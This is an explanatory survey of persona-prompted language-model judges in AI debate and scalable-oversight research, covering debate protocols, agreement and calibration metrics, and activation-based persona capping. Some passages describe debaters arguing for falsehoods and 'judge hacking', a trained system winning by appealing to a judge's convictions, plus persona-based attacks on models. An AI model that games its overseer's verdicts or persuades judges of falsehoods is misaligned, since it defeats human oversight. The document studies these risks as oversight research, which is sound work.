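# Persona-prompted language model judges as stand-ins for people with strong beliefs

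## What a persona-prompted judge is and what it is used for

A persona-prompted judge is a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting one word after another) instructed to give verdicts as a particular kind of person would. The instruction, or prompt, may describe a retired farmer from a rural county, a committed Democrat or someone who distrusts vaccines. The model reads a claim, often with arguments for and against it, and gives a verdict. Comparing its verdicts with those of the same model without a persona, called a default judge, shows what the persona changes.

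Researchers build such judges mostly for contested matters, where people's convictions shape their verdicts. Finding human judges with strong convictions takes time and money. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people to find 68 suitable judges of claims about COVID-19, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus and half of whom doubted it. A simulated judge takes only a few lines of text to create, but it is much harder to establish whether it decides as the person would.

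### How a language model acts as a judge

In Rahman and colleagues' set-up, a standing instruction gives the model its role and, in some conditions, its persona. The model then receives the claim and the first round of arguments from one or two AI advisers. It writes an analysis, which the advisers never see, and asks them a question. After three rounds, it reads the whole transcript, writes its reasons and ends with "true" or "false". The model itself does not change during this process. The persona, claim and arguments are all text in one input, and the verdict is the model's continuation of that text.

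Researchers can also measure a judge's leaning from the model's internal probabilities, when these are available. For such models, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, computed the log-odds of two rival statements (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), which gives both the direction and the strength of the leaning. For commercial models they used written verdicts, with the temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words) at zero. At that setting one persona gives much the same verdict on every run, whereas the verdicts of real people who fit one description vary.

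### Debate and consultancy

Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Both systems see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses.

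In their example, one system proposes a vacation in Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska system replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali system answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge knew nothing about passport processing at the start and only has to weigh the last point. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they treat this as something to test.

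They support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. The analogy replaces the human judge with a fast procedure H that answers yes or no. Alone, H can settle only easy questions q, written H(q). If an adviser may supply supporting material x, H only has to check it, and can settle any question of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) accepts". If an opponent may reply with any y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". With many turns, perfect debaters can lead a suitable H to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. The debaters can shrink the disagreement to one small point, but the judge still has to get that point right. The theorem also lets the designer choose H, which nobody can do with human beings.

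Debate is compared with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that experimenters typically make wrong half the time. The judge can question the adviser but hears no opponent. Carro and colleagues treat this as a model of ordinary training by human feedback, in which a person rates an answer without hearing the case against it. Judges hear a rebuttal only in debate, so a difference in accuracy between the two protocols suggests the value of having an opponent.

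Studies differ in two ways that affect what a persona can do. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, whereas current experiments usually assign opposite sides, so one debater defends a falsehood. The judges of Rahman and colleagues ask questions during the debate, while those of Carro and colleagues read a finished transcript. A persona in an interactive debate can therefore influence which evidence comes up as well as how much weight it gets.

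### Why the judge's prior beliefs matter

A prior belief is what a judge thinks about a matter before hearing any argument. Prior beliefs matter mainly when judges cannot check every answer for themselves. Researchers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, assume this is the case. A judge who cannot verify an answer relies on the arguments and on whether they fit what she already thinks.

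Psychologists call the second habit belief bias, which means rating an argument by whether you agree with its conclusion, regardless of its logic. Irving and colleagues worried about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The honest opponent may have a sound refutation, but one that rests on premises both debaters accept and the judge rejects. If a system is trained with the judge's verdicts as the reward, it can also learn to win by appealing to the judge's convictions, a failure that Carro and colleagues call judge hacking.

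A correct general belief can still lead someone to misjudge a specific claim. Rahman and colleagues describe a person who rightly thinks that masks protect against COVID-19 and must judge whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The claim is true, but it sounds like an argument against masks. Carro and colleagues built their whole test set around how general beliefs affect specific judgments. For instance, a person who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, and to doubt that it restricted a working market.

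Both teams sort judges by general belief. Rahman and colleagues call a judge mainstream if it accepts the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and skeptical if it doubts it. Carro and colleagues call a judge grounded if it starts from a true general statement about the topic and erroneous if it starts from a false one. Both teams also record each judge's verdict on the specific claim before any argument, so that they can count belief reversals, which are changes in the verdict from true to false or from false to true after the arguments.

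### Where the idea came from

Irving and colleagues had already proposed in 2018 that models should do most of the judging. Because human time is expensive, they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and checking it by showing the same debate to the model and to a person. Their own experiment involved no people or language. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when two competing programs chose them. A year later, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether people are good enough as judges. They suggested that debate could extend the reasoning of a strong judge and magnify the prejudices of a weak one, perhaps with a threshold of ability in between. AI systems of the time could not debate in ordinary language, so they called for experiments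 with people as both debaters and the judge. Language models now serve as the debaters and often as the judge.

The persona came from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned each respondent in real American surveys into a short first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"), which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, then continued. They called the results silicon samples. They reasoned that a model trained on the writing of many groups contains many distributions of opinion, and that the right opening text selects one of them. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the model gives P(V | B), a real survey gives P(B), and the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backstories estimates the population's vote. They claimed that the samples match groups of people, and expressly did not claim that a model can simulate a specific individual. Social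 scientists have widely adopted the method, as *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) recounts. However, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) points to a growing number of studies in which the samples do not match the human distributions.

### Three kinds of persona

Persona prompts differ in how much they leave the model to guess. Take the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Three invented prompts could introduce it:

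- A demographic persona states traits such as age and education: "You are a 61-year-old woman from a rural area. You left school at 18. Is this claim true or false?"
- A political persona states a party or ideology: "You are a lifelong Republican and a strong conservative. Is this claim true or false?"
- A belief persona states opinions on the matter itself: "You think masks give no real protection against COVID-19. Is this claim true or false?"

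Given the demographic persona, the model has to infer an opinion about masks from age, place and schooling, and then infer a verdict from that opinion. The first inference is weak because 61-year-old rural women disagree about masks, and a model that makes it confidently is applying a stereotype. Party predicts opinions about the pandemic better in the United States, though plenty of conservatives wore masks willingly. The belief persona states the opinion, so the model doesn't have to guess it, but the verdict could still go either way. Someone who thinks masks are useless might accept the claim because cloth masks seem especially useless, or reject it because neither kind works and so neither is worse. If the claim were simply that masks protect people, the prompt would contain the answer, and the test would measure little more than whether the model follows instructions.

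Studies mix these kinds of persona. Rahman and colleagues' persona prompt lists nine background traits, including political stance, and thirteen yes-or-no answers about COVID-19, all copied from a real participant. Carro and colleagues relied mainly on belief prompts, and in some conditions added randomly drawn attributes for disability, religion, race, gender and party. They treat party as a demographic attribute, but it seems better to keep the two apart, because a party label implies a set of opinions and an age does not. When a persona is copied from a real person, researchers can also compare the model's verdicts with that person's, which they can't do for a persona assembled at random.

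Carro and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on what would count as a belief in a language model. In a belief persona, the prior belief is an instruction to the model, and the evidence that the instruction worked is the verdict the model gives before it reads any arguments.

### Three jobs, two of them at odds

The use closest to the 2018 proposal is prediction. A researcher wants to know how a group of people would decide, say before paying for a large experiment, and uses the model as a cheap forecast. The natural measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a model judge and a human judge give the same verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. If the person would wrongly reject the claim about cloth masks, a good predictor rejects it too.

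In replacement, the model takes over from human judges because it judges better. It is evaluated on accuracy against known answers, and the human verdict is only a baseline to beat. Rahman and colleagues argue for this use when they report that, after debates, their persona-prompted judges were right more often than the people whose profiles they were given. On the cloth-mask claim, a good replacement answers "true", whatever the person would have answered.

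The last use of persona prompts is to add variety to a panel of judges. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of several judges as a remedy for belief bias, and Irving and Askell cited Condorcet's jury theorem in support. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of seven about 71%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than a single judge, at about 35% and 29%. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them helps little, and giving them different personas is an attempt to make their mistakes differ. For this to work, each judge must be right more often than not and wrong on different cases from the others, but it need not resemble any actual person.

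A judge used to predict a person's answers should reproduce that person's errors, but a judge used to replace the person should avoid them. If a person is right on a share h of true-or-false claims and a model on a share m, the two can agree on at most 1 − |h − m| of the claims. For a person who is right on 70 claims in 100, a flawless model agrees with her on exactly 70. A model that is right on 80 agrees with her on at most 90, and only if it is right wherever she is. A perfect simulation agrees on all 100 but is right on only 70, so replacing her with it would not improve accuracy. A persona-prompted judge that is more accurate than the person it simulates is therefore, to that extent, a less faithful simulation.

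One could try to have both by simulating the person at her best. Irving and Askell discuss such an ideal, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. It is the answer someone would give with unlimited time, all relevant knowledge and her biases corrected. This makes sense for questions of value, since two people could reach that state and still want different things. But for a factual claim, such as one about cloth masks, it removes the reason for having a persona, because every fully informed and unbiased judge would give the same answer.

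Prompts often ask the model both to take on a person's views and to judge the question on its merits. Rahman and colleagues give the model a participant's opinions and then tell it to stay "analytical and objective" and to determine the truth. Carro and colleagues tell theirs to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but to revise that perspective if the debate provides strong enough reasons. They concede that the two instructions may conflict, so some of their results may reflect how a model balances them. Combining the instructions makes a change of verdict hard to interpret. If a model with a skeptical persona ends up accepting the scientific view, it may be imitating a person whom the arguments convinced, or it may have dropped the persona and answered from its training.

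## How to tell whether a simulated judge matches a real one

A debate study usually collects three things from each judge: a verdict before the arguments, a verdict after them, and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Researchers can compare a person with her simulation only if both judge the same claims after the same arguments. The examples below use an invented participant, Ann, who judges 100 true-or-false claims, and a model that judges the same claims with Ann's profile in its prompt.

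### Agreement, and how much of it is chance

If Ann and the model give the same verdict on 74 of the 100 claims, their agreement rate is 74%. That looks like a good match, but two competent judges agree often even when nothing connects them. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the claims, Ann is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the claims and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. On a two-way question two wrong verdicts are the same verdict, so they agree on 62% of the claims by chance. For any accuracies a and b:

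chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Ann's 74% is therefore only 12 points higher than a stranger's agreement rate would be. Chance agreement always exceeds 50% when both judges are right more often than not, so Rahman and colleagues used too easy a test when they compared the rate at which their model judges agreed with their human judges with 50%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, built a score on this correction and called it error consistency:

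error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The score is 1 if both judges are right and wrong on exactly the same claims, 0 if they overlap only as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less. For Ann and the model it is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters. Geirhos and colleagues use it to compare whether the judges' answers are right. Researchers can also apply kappa to the answers themselves, to correct for how often each judge says "true". For example, two judges who each reject 90% of claims will agree on 82% of them by chance.

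Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image-recognition networks see as people do by showing altered pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings, to people and to sixteen networks. The overlap in which pictures people got wrong was well beyond chance, and the overlap among networks was even greater. But error consistency between networks and people, meaning the overlap in their errors beyond chance, was close to zero in two of the three experiments. Accuracy alone can't reveal this, because it measures only how many errors there are.

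Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for two equally accurate judges, a score between 0 and 1 equals the share of answers that one copies from the other, assuming that the copier answers independently the rest of the time. For example, two judges who are each right on 70% of claims would agree on 58% by chance. If one copies half of the other's answers, they agree on 50% + 0.5 × 58% = 79% of claims, and the score is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5.

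The score is harder to interpret when the model and the person differ in accuracy. If their accuracies are 80% and 70%, they can agree on at most 90% of items, which limits the score to 0.28 / 0.38, or about 0.74. A model that is always right scores 0 whatever verdicts Ann gives. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend test items that people get right half the time, because the score then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy. They also found that the score's 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study judged about nine debates each, which is too few to estimate the score for one person, though a study of that kind can estimate it for a group's pooled verdicts.

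Pooling also creates a problem because some claims are hard for everybody, and this alone pushes the score above zero. A sensible control is to compare Ann with the default judge and with the simulations of other participants. If her own simulation matches her no better than those do, the persona has captured nothing particular to her.

### The limit that people set

No simulation should match all of Ann's answers, because she would change some of them herself if asked again. A 2026 update to *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared the answers that 200 people gave two weeks apart. They repeated 80% of their answers on the General Social Survey (a long-running American questionnaire), 58% on a personality test and 53% in economic games. Simulations of the same people, which Claude Opus 5.5 produced from interviews with them, repeated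 96%, 92% and 89% of their own answers on a second run.

Researchers often allow for this by dividing one agreement rate by another:

normalized accuracy = (simulation's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with herself)

If the model matches Ann on 60% of the claims and she repeats 80% of her verdicts, the normalized accuracy is 75%. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report normalized accuracies of 85% on the General Social Survey and 88% on behavioral economics experiments, from studies that simulated particular individuals.

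Normalized accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose Ann leans one way on every claim and gives that verdict 80% of the time. If asked twice, she will repeat her verdict on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the claims. A model that always gives her likelier verdict will match her on 80%, for a normalized accuracy of 80/68 = 118%. A model that varies its verdicts exactly as she does will match her on only 68%, for a normalized accuracy of 100%. A model can therefore score higher than a faithful copy of Ann by being more consistent than she is. Where researchers asked each question only once, the agreement between two people with similar beliefs can serve as a benchmark instead. This benchmark is rougher, but it is fairer for a persona that describes only a group.

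### Group gaps and changes of mind

The group gap is the accuracy of one belief group minus that of the other:

group gap = accuracy of mainstream judges − accuracy of skeptical judges

If real mainstream judges are right on 75% of claims and skeptical ones on 65%, the gap is 10 points. Simulated judges at 85% and 60% have a gap of 25 points, so the personas exaggerate the difference. Simulated judges at 95% and 85% reproduce the 10-point gap, but both groups are 20 points too accurate, so the gap should be reported with the two accuracies.

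Small errors can badly distort the gap between two groups if they run in opposite directions. If 60% of one group and 50% of an equally large group accept a claim, and the model predicts 65% and 45%, its overall average of 55% is correct, but it has doubled the gap from 10 points to 20. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

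Belief reversals need a rate for each direction, since a judge can be talked out of a correct verdict as well as into one:

harmful reversal rate = verdicts that went from right to wrong / verdicts right at the start

beneficial reversal rate = verdicts that went from wrong to right / verdicts wrong at the start

Suppose Ann judges 100 claims and is right about 60 before the debates. The debates lead her to abandon 6 of those correct verdicts, a harmful rate of 10%, and to correct 12 of the other 40, a beneficial rate of 30%, so she ends up right on 66. The model also starts with 60, loses none, gains 6 and ends at 66. Its accuracy matches hers before and after the debates, but she changed 18 verdicts and the model changed 6. Some studies divide by all verdicts instead, which would make Ann's rates 6% and 12%, so rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

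Reversal rates are also hard to compare when the judges start with different views. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with matched human participants. No model reproduced the participants' initial stances, and without the real ones, the simulated changes of belief differed significantly from the human changes. When the models were given realistic starting stances, the difference was no longer statistically significant for some models, but not for all. A non-significant difference doesn't establish a match, particularly in a small sample. Still, the result suggests giving the model Ann's actual first verdicts, or comparing reversals only on claims where she and the model began with the same verdict.

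### Confidence and calibration

A judge is well calibrated if claims she rates at 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. The Brier score measures this. A verdict given with confidence c, written as a probability, scores (1 − c)² if it is right and c² if it is wrong. The judge's score is the average over her verdicts, so lower is better. If Ann is 80% confident on ten claims and right on eight, she scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If she is right on only six, she scores 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. Rahman and colleagues' human judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

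The rating scale complicates this comparison. Carro and colleagues label 0 "not at all confident", so a judge who is guessing may enter 0 even though she has a 50% chance of being right. Her correct guesses then get the worst possible Brier score. Models may also use the scale differently from people, which would make their scores differ even if the underlying certainty were the same.

A simulation of Ann should match her calibration, whether good or bad. If she is right on 60% of the claims she rates at 90, her simulation should be right on about 60% of the claims it rates at 90. This matters because overseers may want to keep only confident verdicts. Carro and colleagues' human judges were right 61.3% of the time after debate, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75. A simulation that matched the judges' accuracy but not their confidence would mislead anyone who used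 it to choose a confidence threshold.

### Spread within a group, and what averages hide

Spread is how much the members of a group differ from one another. If a share p of the group accepts a claim, two members picked at random disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is 48% for real skeptics who split 60 to 40, but 9.5% for simulated skeptics if 95% of them give the same verdict. The difference between the real and simulated probabilities, averaged over many claims, measures flattening.

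Hullman and colleagues cite six studies that found less variance in model answers than in human ones. Low variance inflates effect sizes, because psychologists often calculate them by dividing the difference between groups by the standard deviation. A difference of 10 points is a small effect of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 50 points, and a medium one of 0.5 if it is 20. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that researchers who use such data to plan a human study will recruit far too few people.

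Even when the average and the spread match, individual verdicts may not. Suppose 60 of 100 people accept a claim and so do 60 of their 100 simulations. The share of people who agree with their own simulation could be anything from 20% to 100%, and it would be 52% if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) scores simulated survey answers separately for the overall distribution and for individuals. Of three prompting methods, the one with examples in the prompt came closest to the real distribution, at a distance of 0.23, against 0.48 and 0.72 for the others. But its correlation with individual respondents was only 0.18, while the method with a distance of 0.48 had a correlation of 0.31. Which method is better depends on whether the simulation is meant to forecast a group or stand in for a person.

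### Thousands of verdicts, a few dozen judges

Simulated verdicts are so cheap that studies can collect them by the thousand, and a standard significance test would then treat tiny differences as certain. But verdicts by one persona resemble one another. If each persona gives m verdicts and any two of them correlate at ρ, then n verdicts carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

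effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 40 personas, 50 verdicts each and a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between verdicts from the same persona, the 2,000 verdicts are equivalent to 2,000 / 10.8, or about 185, independent verdicts. Collecting 500 verdicts from each persona, 20,000 in all, raises this to about 198, and adding more verdicts per persona can't raise it above 200.

Asking the same persona again adds little for the same reason. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated answers to one prompt may be independent draws from the model, but they all share one training history, unlike answers from different people. Different personas run on one model share it too. Carro and colleagues analyzed 507 human decisions and over 75,000 model decisions, but the model decisions concern the same 100 items, so their panel tests group decisions by item. Rahman and colleagues' regressions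 include a term for each participant, and *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) computes confidence intervals by resampling whole respondents rather than single answers.

More simulated data can make a conclusion worse. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give the example of a question to which 40% of people but 60% of simulated people answer yes. With 1,000 simulated answers, the usual 95% interval runs from about 57% to 63%, which is narrow but excludes the true 40%. To avoid this, they take similar questions that people have already answered, find the largest number of simulated answers at which the interval still covers the human average often enough, and use that number for new questions. After an adjustment for how much they widened the intervals, this number estimates how many real people the model is worth.

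### Correcting a large simulated sample with a small human one

Many researchers check that a model resembles people on some questions and then trust it on others. Hullman and colleagues argue that this gives no statistical guarantee, partly because the model may have met the test questions in training. They cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models with people on new scenarios. They favor measuring the model's error on a small human sample and subtracting it.

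Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, supply the method. Researchers question n people and also simulate those same people, which shows how far the model is off on average. They then simulate a much larger number N of people whom they never question:

estimate = model's average for the N people − average of (model's answer − person's answer) for the n people

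Suppose researchers want to know what share of skeptics accept a claim after a debate. They recruit 100 skeptics and have survey profiles of 10,000 more. Of the 100, 45 accept the claim, but the model predicts that 55 will, so it is 10 points too high. For the other 10,000, the model predicts 57%, and subtracting the 10-point error gives a corrected estimate of 47%.

The combined estimate has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(V(error)/n + V(model)/N), where V stands for variance, while the margin from people alone is 1.96 × √(V(people)/n). If the model is wrong about 20 of the 100 people, the variance of its error is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, against 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.25 for the human answers. The margin shrinks from 9.8 points to 8.6, which would take about 129 people without the model. If the model is wrong about 30 people, the error variance rises to 0.29 and the margin grows to 10.6 points, so adding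 the model makes the estimate less precise.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adding a weight λ, so the estimate becomes the people's average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for the others). Setting λ = 0 removes the model, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. Researchers choose the λ that gives the smallest margin, here about 0.61 for the better model and 0.41 for the worse one.

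| Model right about | People alone | λ = 1 | Best λ | People needed to match best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 people | ±9.8 points | ±8.6 | ±7.7 | about 160 |
| 70 of 100 people | ±9.8 points | ±10.6 | ±8.9 | about 120 |

With plenty of simulated answers and the best weight, the method multiplies the effective size of the human sample by roughly 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the model's answers and the people's. Doubling the effective size takes a correlation of about 0.71. Gains so far have been much smaller. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and reached gains of up to 14%.

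The method therefore saves effort mainly when human verdicts are expensive and the model predicts individuals well. The simulated profiles must also come from the same population as the people, and the model must not have learned from those people's answers. A correction measured on paid online participants may not hold for profiles from a national survey. Hullman and colleagues caution that by the time researchers have enough people to measure the model's error reliably, they may have enough to do without the model. The method also corrects only averages, such as a group's accuracy or its harmful reversal rate, so if the model misjudges what Ann would decide, that verdict stays wrong.

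## Judges given true or false beliefs by prompt

Rahman and colleagues copied each persona from a real participant. Carro and colleagues, in a paper accepted at the NeurIPS 2026 machine learning conference, used a simpler design. They sorted people by whether they held a true or a false belief about a technology, wrote the same two beliefs into language model prompts, and gave the people and the models the same debates to judge. The simulated judges don't correspond to particular participants, so only groups can be compared. But the design shows the effect of a single belief, which is hard to see when a prompt lists nine traits and thirteen opinions.

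### Ten technologies, each with a true and a false side

The ten topics are supersonic aircraft, 3D bioprinting, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), lab-grown embryo models, exascale computing, pictures of black holes, and planets outside the solar system. Each topic has one pair of general statements and ten pairs of specific ones. For exascale computing, the true general statement is that scientists have built computers that do a billion billion calculations per second, and the false one is that they have not yet done so. One specific pair is about Frontier, an American supercomputer from 2022. The true statement is that it was the first public machine to reach that speed, and the false one is that it was the first to reach a thousandth of it. Someone who accepts the false general statement should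 lean towards the false specific one.

Carro and colleagues wanted topics on which laypeople have weak opinions, unlike COVID-19, and they found them. In their human experiments, people's general and specific beliefs matched 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them. At least one "true" statement, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, is disputable. A well-informed participant could reject it because printed tissue is far from a working kidney, and so end up in the erroneous group.

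Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of specific statements. Each wrote three turns of at most 100 words, without access to source documents. The debater with the false specific statement also had to argue from the false general one throughout. In the debate on American policy towards supersonic flight, one debater points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replies that a government can't ban something that does not work yet. Each debate has two versions, one with the correct side first and one with it second, which makes 200 transcripts.

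The human sample was 507 people recruited through Prolific and split across five conditions. Of these, 261 judged alone: 80 in consultancy, 92 who read a debate and answered the same question again, and 89 who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. The others then discussed the debate in panels. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, and counted as a grounded or erroneous judge depending on which of the two general statements they chose.

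The simulated judges ran on five commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three small open ones (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B).

### How the models got their beliefs

Unlike the human judges, the models mostly started without false beliefs. Without a belief in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct specific statement 85% of the time before any debate, and the other commercial models did so 85% to 93% of the time. This left few errors for a debate to correct, so the researchers had to create some by putting false beliefs in the prompts.

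The main method was a system prompt, an instruction the model reads before anything else. It states that the model is a judge with a prior belief, gives the true or false general statement, and asks for authentic answers from that perspective. Before the debate, the commercial models' verdicts on specific claims matched the assigned general belief 87% of the time (91% for true beliefs and 83% for false ones). These verdicts followed the assigned beliefs more closely than people's verdicts followed their own beliefs.

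For the open models, the researchers tried two additions, the randomly drawn demographic profile and persona capping. The profile has almost no bearing on factual questions such as whether anyone has photographed a black hole. Persona capping changes the numbers inside the model instead of the text it reads.

### Persona capping step by step

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called its activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to recognizable features of the output.

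Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to the character it is playing. They had three open models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average over the model's ordinary replies, which gave a direction, v, that points towards the model's default character, the helpful assistant. The projection ⟨h, v⟩, which is how far a set of activations h extends along v, measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

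Models sometimes drift away from the assistant, for instance in long emotional conversations, and Lu and colleagues wanted to prevent this. They set a threshold τ and applied this rule at several layers:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. If the projection is 2, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds three units of v and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The parts of h that point in other directions stay the same. Although the method is called "capping", the threshold is a floor. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes it as a lower bound on projections and reports that floors calibrated on English text do not transfer to other languages. With the best settings, Lu and colleagues cut harmful replies to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without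 loss on four benchmarks.

Carro and colleagues used the same rule for the opposite purpose, to push a model into a character and keep it there:

1. They chose 20 personas, ten whom they expected to hold true beliefs about science (a physicist, an astronomer, an atheist biologist) and ten whom they expected to hold false ones (someone afraid of flying, a peace activist, a Christian conservative).
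2. They wrote three descriptions of each persona and had the model answer 50 open-ended science questions under each description, which gave 150 answers per persona.
3. They averaged the activations over those answers, subtracted the average over the model's default answers, and scaled the result to length one. This v points from the default assistant towards the persona.
4. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the persona's own projections, so that three quarters of the persona's answers lay above the floor.
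5. They applied the rule at eight consecutive layers, layers 14 to 21 in Qwen and similar windows in the other two models. They had chosen the window by trial on Qwen alone.

The first step is the weak point because the direction v captures who seems to be speaking, and the researchers then rely on that sort of person to hold the wrong belief. Fear of flying might go with doubts about supersonic airliners, but it's hard to see why it would go with doubts about quantum computers. Six of the ten personas on the erroneous side are religious. The researchers supplied that stereotype, and the model could only reproduce it.

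Capping alone produced specific verdicts that matched the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the plain belief prompt. Llama and Qwen judges under "erroneous" capping still picked the true statement almost two thirds of the time. Combining the belief prompt, demographics and capping raised the match rate to 79%, which is not significantly better than the belief prompt alone. Capping also damaged Gemma's knowledge. Its grounded judges started at 59% to 66% accuracy, compared with 72% for Gemma with no intervention.

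### People and Claude Sonnet 4 after the same debates

Carro and colleagues report reversals as shares of all verdicts. The last two columns below convert them into beneficial and harmful reversal rates.

| Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, erroneous | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| People, grounded | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |
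| Claude Sonnet 4, erroneous | 13.1% | 8.1% | 13 of 172 (8%) | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, grounded | 91.4% | 93.4% | 12 of 17 (71%) | 8 of 181 (4%) |

During the debate, the gap between judges with true and false beliefs shrank from 42 points to 26 in people and grew from 78 to 85 in the model. People corrected about a third of their wrong verdicts whether their general belief was true or false. Their general belief affected their initial verdicts much more than their response to the debate. In Claude Sonnet 4, the assigned belief affected both. The model corrected most of its errors when the correction agreed with its prompt and few when it did not. When given a false belief, it abandoned nearly all of its initially correct verdicts.

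The human figures come from 45 erroneous and 47 grounded judges. The overall rise in accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant (p = .028), but the rise among erroneous judges alone is not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .163). The 24-point figure may also be too high, because erroneous participants in this condition happened to start at 20%, while those in the other four conditions started at between 30% and 38%. A group that starts unusually low by chance tends to rise on a second measurement anyway.

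The people who later joined panels also read a debate alone and answered again before any discussion, so their answers can be included. With them included, the 143 erroneous people rose from 28% to 44% and the 181 grounded people rose from 65% to 70%. The gap shrank from 37 points to 26, a smaller change but in the same direction.

Claude's changes are also small, and neither is significant on its own. A cautious reading is that its gap did not shrink. There is some evidence that the gap grew, because assigned beliefs also pulled Claude's verdicts further apart after debates in the paper's panel experiments and in a variant where judges read a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. After the debate on American policy, for example, the second question might be whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who learned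 from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should do better on this question too. Erroneous people answered correctly 31% of the time before the debate and 48% of the time on a different question after it. Claude's erroneous judges fell from 15% to 6%, while its grounded judges rose from 89% to 96%.

Consultancy, in which judges heard a single adviser who was wrong half the time, reversed the pattern. People's group gap hardly moved (23 points before, 24 after), and their confidence rose from 57 to 73 although their accuracy did not improve. Claude's gap fell from 81 points to 54, because grounded judges dropped from 92% to 75% and erroneous ones rose from 11% to 21%. The model's answers tended to shift toward whichever side was presented. A researcher who used Claude to forecast which protocol helps misinformed people would have picked consultancy, but the people in this study gained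 only from debate.

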